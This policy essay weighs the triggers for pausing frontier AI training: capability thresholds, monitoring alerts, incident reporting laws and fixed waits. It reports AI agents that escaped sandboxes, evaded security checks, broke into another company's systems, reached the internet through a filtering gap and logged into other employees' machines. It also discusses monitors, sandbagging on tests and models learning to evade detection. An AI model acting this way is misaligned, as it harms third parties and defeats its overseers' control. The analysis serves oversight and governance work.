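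Narayanan and Kapoor object to any calculation of this kind. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes or a precise model of future ones. Forecasters' estimates therefore differ by orders of magnitude, and the size and even the direction of a policy's effects are uncertain too. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject, an objection the formula does not account for. Their criticism is a good reason not to trust any particular total. But doing nothing also has unknown effects, and the formula at least shows which unknowns a decision depends on.

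A pause is also worth less if some of the danger comes from models that already exist. Suppose half of the 1-point fall in risk was supposed to come from preventing a disaster caused by today's models. Halting training would not prevent that disaster, so the benefit of the pause would be only $2.75 trillion. With rivals adding 0.5 points of risk, the pause would produce a net loss of $2 trillion instead of a net gain of $0.75 trillion. Isolating or withdrawing the existing models might recover the other half of the benefit, and a government could require that with or without a pause.

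## Which findings trigger action in laws and company policies

A government or company that may have to isolate a model or stop training one needs a rule for when to do so. Existing and proposed rules use four kinds of trigger: a level of capability, an observed behaviour, an incident, or a fixed waiting period that applies regardless of findings. The July intrusion is a good test of these triggers because OpenAI's agents had been getting around their restrictions for eight weeks before they attacked another company.

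Few of these rules are binding. The European Union and California have laws in force, but the US federal measures aimed at the most capable models are bills, an executive order and a White House accord.

### Capability thresholds

The crudest threshold is the amount of computing used to train a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Anthropic's proposed policy framework of June 2026 combines a threshold of 10²⁵ operations with a test of revenue or spending, and sorts the dangers into four categories.

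Operations are fairly easy to count, but the count determines only which companies have to follow the rules. OpenAI would have exceeded all these thresholds long before July, while DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would exceed none of them.

Company frameworks set requirements based on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical" capability, it must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

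A rule that applies at deployment would not have stopped the July agents, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack. The Critical level would have applied, but OpenAI had not yet assigned any model to it. The first model at that level was GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

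The threshold worked better for Astra than it had for the July agents, because OpenAI acted when it only suspected that Astra had reached it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. On 1 September, more than three weeks later, it announced that Astra met the threshold.

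Astra crossed a threshold for hacking, which is only one of the abilities that matter for loss of control. OpenAI's framework also sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI self-improvement. The April 2025 version has no threshold for a model's ability to undermine safeguards, which it lists only as a topic for further research. The US executive order of June 2026 also concentrates on cyber capabilities. Hacking skill is a reasonable proxy for an agent's ability to get out of a sandbox, but a poor one for its ability to stay hidden afterwards.

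The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework deals with the problem more directly, covering models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It also extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels of skill at AI research.

The Institute for Security and Technology objects that metrics for loss of control do not yet exist. Testers can check whether a model writes a working exploit, but no accepted test measures how close a model is to escaping control, partly because that also depends on how inclined the model is to try and on what its operator lets it access. A model might also deliberately do badly on any such test.

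This is a strong objection to putting a number in a statute, but a weaker one to making companies justify their decisions in writing, which is roughly what the EU's Code of Practice does. Companies that sign the Code must treat loss of control as one of four specified systemic risks, define their own risk tiers, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they go ahead. The obvious weakness is that each company sets the standard it has to meet. The Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the European Commission start enforcing them in August 2026.

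SB 53 makes some company promises enforceable, because California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. OpenAI now has two frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is tied to its legal duties, while its *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that may go beyond the law, and it may define catastrophic risk differently. A regulator may therefore find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

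### Observed behaviour

A company can also act when it sees a model misbehave, without waiting for harm or for a metric. Under a rule that OpenAI announced in August, a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use.

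The August rule would probably have stopped the test that led to the July attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious scanning to the agents but let the run continue. The rule would have required them to ask whether the alarm was false, and they knew it was not. Pausing that day would have halted the run 12 days before the agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

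On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule, an agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff acknowledged the alert within minutes. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand. If the rule covered this alert, they overran the limit by about two hours.

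False alarms make such a rule hard to keep. Suppose 10 runs in a million contain a real violation, and the monitor catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 1 run in every 1,000. Staff would receive about 1,010 alarms per million runs, of which only about 1% would be real. People who have dismissed a hundred false alarms will be tempted to dismiss the next one, or at least to let the run continue while they look.

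If a company trains its models against whatever its monitors catch, the number of alerts will fall whether the models learn to behave or learn to misbehave in ways the monitors miss.

Deciding when to restart a paused model is also a matter of judgement. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved, then replayed some of the situations with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model logged into other machines without a good reason and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees. A replay like this is good evidence that a company has fixed the failures it knows about, but not that it has fixed others.

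Anthropic instead responded to incidents involving its models by raising its estimate of misalignment risk to "low", but it continued to train and release models. That may have been the right decision if the risk was still low. If no rating would require the company to stop, the ratings mostly serve to inform people outside it.

SB 53 requires developers to report one kind of model behaviour, the use of deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The requirement applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

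The July agents arguably meet the first condition, because they tried to get past automated security checks during a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. The wording does not clearly settle whether they meet the second. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that an attempt to fool an examiner who didn't exist is not a sign of a coming catastrophe. A prosecutor could answer that hundreds of agents had cooperated in an unauthorised attack on another company.

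### Incidents

Most of the legal duties begin once something has gone wrong. The three main sets of rules treat an incident like July's quite differently.

| Rule | Does loss of control count if nobody is hurt? | Time allowed for a report | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | No, unless the deception clause applies | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | In force |
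| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it involves a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days for such a breach | In force for companies that signed |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | 72 hours | Bill in the US House |

The EU's AI Act mainly governs models that a company puts on the European market, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not require it to report an attack by an unreleased research model. But a few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, which weakens that argument.

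Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements, including independent audits and incident reports, that increase with the developer's size. As introduced, the bill applies the reporting duties to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and the heaviest duties to about five companies.

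If the bill had been law in July, OpenAI might have had to report the takeover of its software store within 72 hours of finding it on 5 July. That depends on whether the takeover counted as a loss of control, a term the bill does not define. The report would have been due on 8 July, a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI's leaders thought they were dealing with a software flaw, so they might not have realised they had anything to report. Once OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, it told the public within a day, faster than any of these rules would have required. A reporting deadline does little to shorten the longer delay before that, when OpenAI did not understand what its agents were doing.

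A report would not have stopped the agents either. The bill would not let the government demand further documents, and the Department of Commerce would have no duty to act on what it received.

Under a stronger power in the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with penalties of up to $10 million for each day of violation. Covering internal use matters because companies run their strongest models internally. But the bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and what was known about the agents in early July would not easily have supported a finding that they posed an imminent risk of one.

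Lawmakers have proposed other off switches. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies, but Stan reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order directing the state to work towards a regularly tested off switch for the most capable models. Some experts think a switch would not be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world that companies have built to keep working when any single part fails.

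None of the federal bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

An incident trigger works well for failures that people can survive and study, but it offers no protection against a first failure from which they cannot recover. A threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion makes the rule more vulnerable to this problem, because the government would gain its strongest powers only when a disaster was already near.

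### How OpenAI's pauses began and ended

OpenAI has paused work on its most capable models several times since July without any legal order. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then went through the affected work one piece at a time.

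On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The July incident and the early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level had prompted the pause. OpenAI used the time to strengthen and attack its research environments and to extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence about the behaviour of smaller runs.

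The agent that reached the chatbot prompted the next pause. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It restarted after investigating the cause and adding blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved.

The September pause ended mainly because OpenAI had repaired the environment. That is a sensible condition for resuming after a containment failure, and OpenAI could check it fairly quickly, but it does not require evidence that other models have become less inclined to look for a way out. The condition for lifting the hold on the largest run was more demanding, because OpenAI also wanted more evidence of alignment.

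In November, OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* how it now handles models at each stage. It trains frontier models without live internet access because it thinks it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Three barriers surround the training: a sandbox, a virtual machine that separates it from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole cluster. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system is meant to alert security staff and stop the training run automatically.

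OpenAI had its strongest models attack these barriers. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among the findings. Discovering these in a deliberate test is much better than discovering them during training. But the July agents got out through a new route after OpenAI had closed the ones it knew about, and the next weakness may again be one that nobody has looked for.

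OpenAI has also built a central off switch, described in its *Control Room*, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The switch works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function, and it halts the models if the switch itself goes down. It covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure, so it is narrower than the kill switches lawmakers have in mind.

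The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody decides to intervene. In July, five and a half hours passed between the final alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. If staff spend hours deciding, a faster switch barely shortens the response. So the automatic stop is probably the more important change, provided it works better than the one that failed in September.

OpenAI requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model leaves the research stage for internal use, and again before public release. A model in internal use can access the internet, the staff's Slack messages and the company's source code, according to 日本時事新聞. The tests before internal use include replaying records of real coding work to see how the model tends to behave.

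Training normally continues until something sets off an alarm. If safety cases were required, a company could continue only after producing a structured, evidence-based argument that doing so was safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that some structured documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. A safety case for the July test would have had to explain why a shared software store was safe, though it is unclear whether anyone would have spotted the flaw in that explanation.

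### Fixed waiting times

In November, Amodei proposed a fixed wait, meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, as part of his outline for federal legislation. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait needs no measurement, so it works even if a model hides its abilities or recognises a test.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. After training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

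How much the wait slows the company depends on how quickly one generation of models follows another. If a generation would otherwise take G days and the wait adds W days, the company loses at most W / (G + W) of its speed. The wait also limits how many generations can follow one another in a year.

| Wait | Most generations per year | Speed lost if a generation takes 90 days | Speed lost if it takes 30 days |
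| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 26 | 13% | 32% |
| 60 days | 6 | 40% | 67% |
| 90 days | 4 | 50% | 75% |

A fixed wait slows a fast loop more than a slow one, which is useful in a rule against runaway self-improvement. But a limit of 26 generations a year is far too high to matter at present. The real losses would also be smaller than those in the table, because older models could continue the research during the wait, and a company that would have spent two weeks testing a new model anyway would lose almost nothing.

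The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement would need six more generations once it took off. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six of the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei might not dispute the arithmetic, since Anthropic calls its 14 days a small first step, but the company still wants a law in place before it waits the 60 to 90 days it believes are needed.

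This wait mainly addresses the danger that a hidden fault in one model affects its successors, and it helps only if somebody uses the time to look for the fault. No version of it would have prevented the July attack, because the agents were taking a test and Anthropic's rule restricts only the use of a new model in capabilities research.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe a bill introduced in the California legislature on 8 December that would go further if passed. For a set period after the last change to a frontier model's weights, the largest developers could not use the model to automate their own AI research, though they could train and test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. They would also have to keep their research below a fixed share of their computing power. Both rules would start in April 2027. Basing the period on the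 last change to the weights leaves companies less discretion than basing it on whether a model advances the frontier. Lifland and his co-authors support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Because none of the usual triggers caused the delay, outsiders can't predict when Anthropic would delay training again.

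Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with the AI Futures Project's modelling, because a delay can erase much of a company's commercial lead while barely changing when dangerous models arrive.

### Who gets to pull the trigger

All of these rules work only if someone is willing to apply them. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff had most of the facts and advised that the run could continue. Amodei wants companies to host embedded evaluators, like the METR staff now working inside Anthropic. He writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have objected to the decision, but only if they had seen the security team's messages that weekend. To stop the run, they would also have needed the authority to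 do so or a way to reach someone who had it.

Amodei proposes five principles for legislation: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing frontier AI development as a whole. He also wants the government to be able to block risky training. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter that AI company employees signed in July doesn't specify what should trigger a slowdown.

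OpenAI has moved more slowly on pacing. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes common rules on transparency, stronger public bodies to test models before deployment, and help for cyber defenders, but promises specific proposals on pacing "soon". Tests before deployment would have missed the July agents for the same reason as OpenAI's High threshold.

Axios reported that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that established companies are asking for rules they can afford to follow and their smaller rivals can't. It deserves serious attention because audits and resident evaluators cost money, and Anthropic would help shape the standards.

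Two of Amodei's other positions count against it, because a company seeking protection would normally want the opposite. He wants a federal law to set mainly minimum standards, so that states can go further in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of Anthropic, agrees with him on both. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including parts of SB 53.

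Sacks's complaint is also weakened by the size tests, because a small start-up would fall below most of them. A wait that applies only to frontier models also delays the leading companies more than those behind them. The complaint is more persuasive where a company defines its own trigger. If Anthropic decides which of its models advance the frontier, and OpenAI decides when a capability is Critical, each has some control over when its own rules apply.
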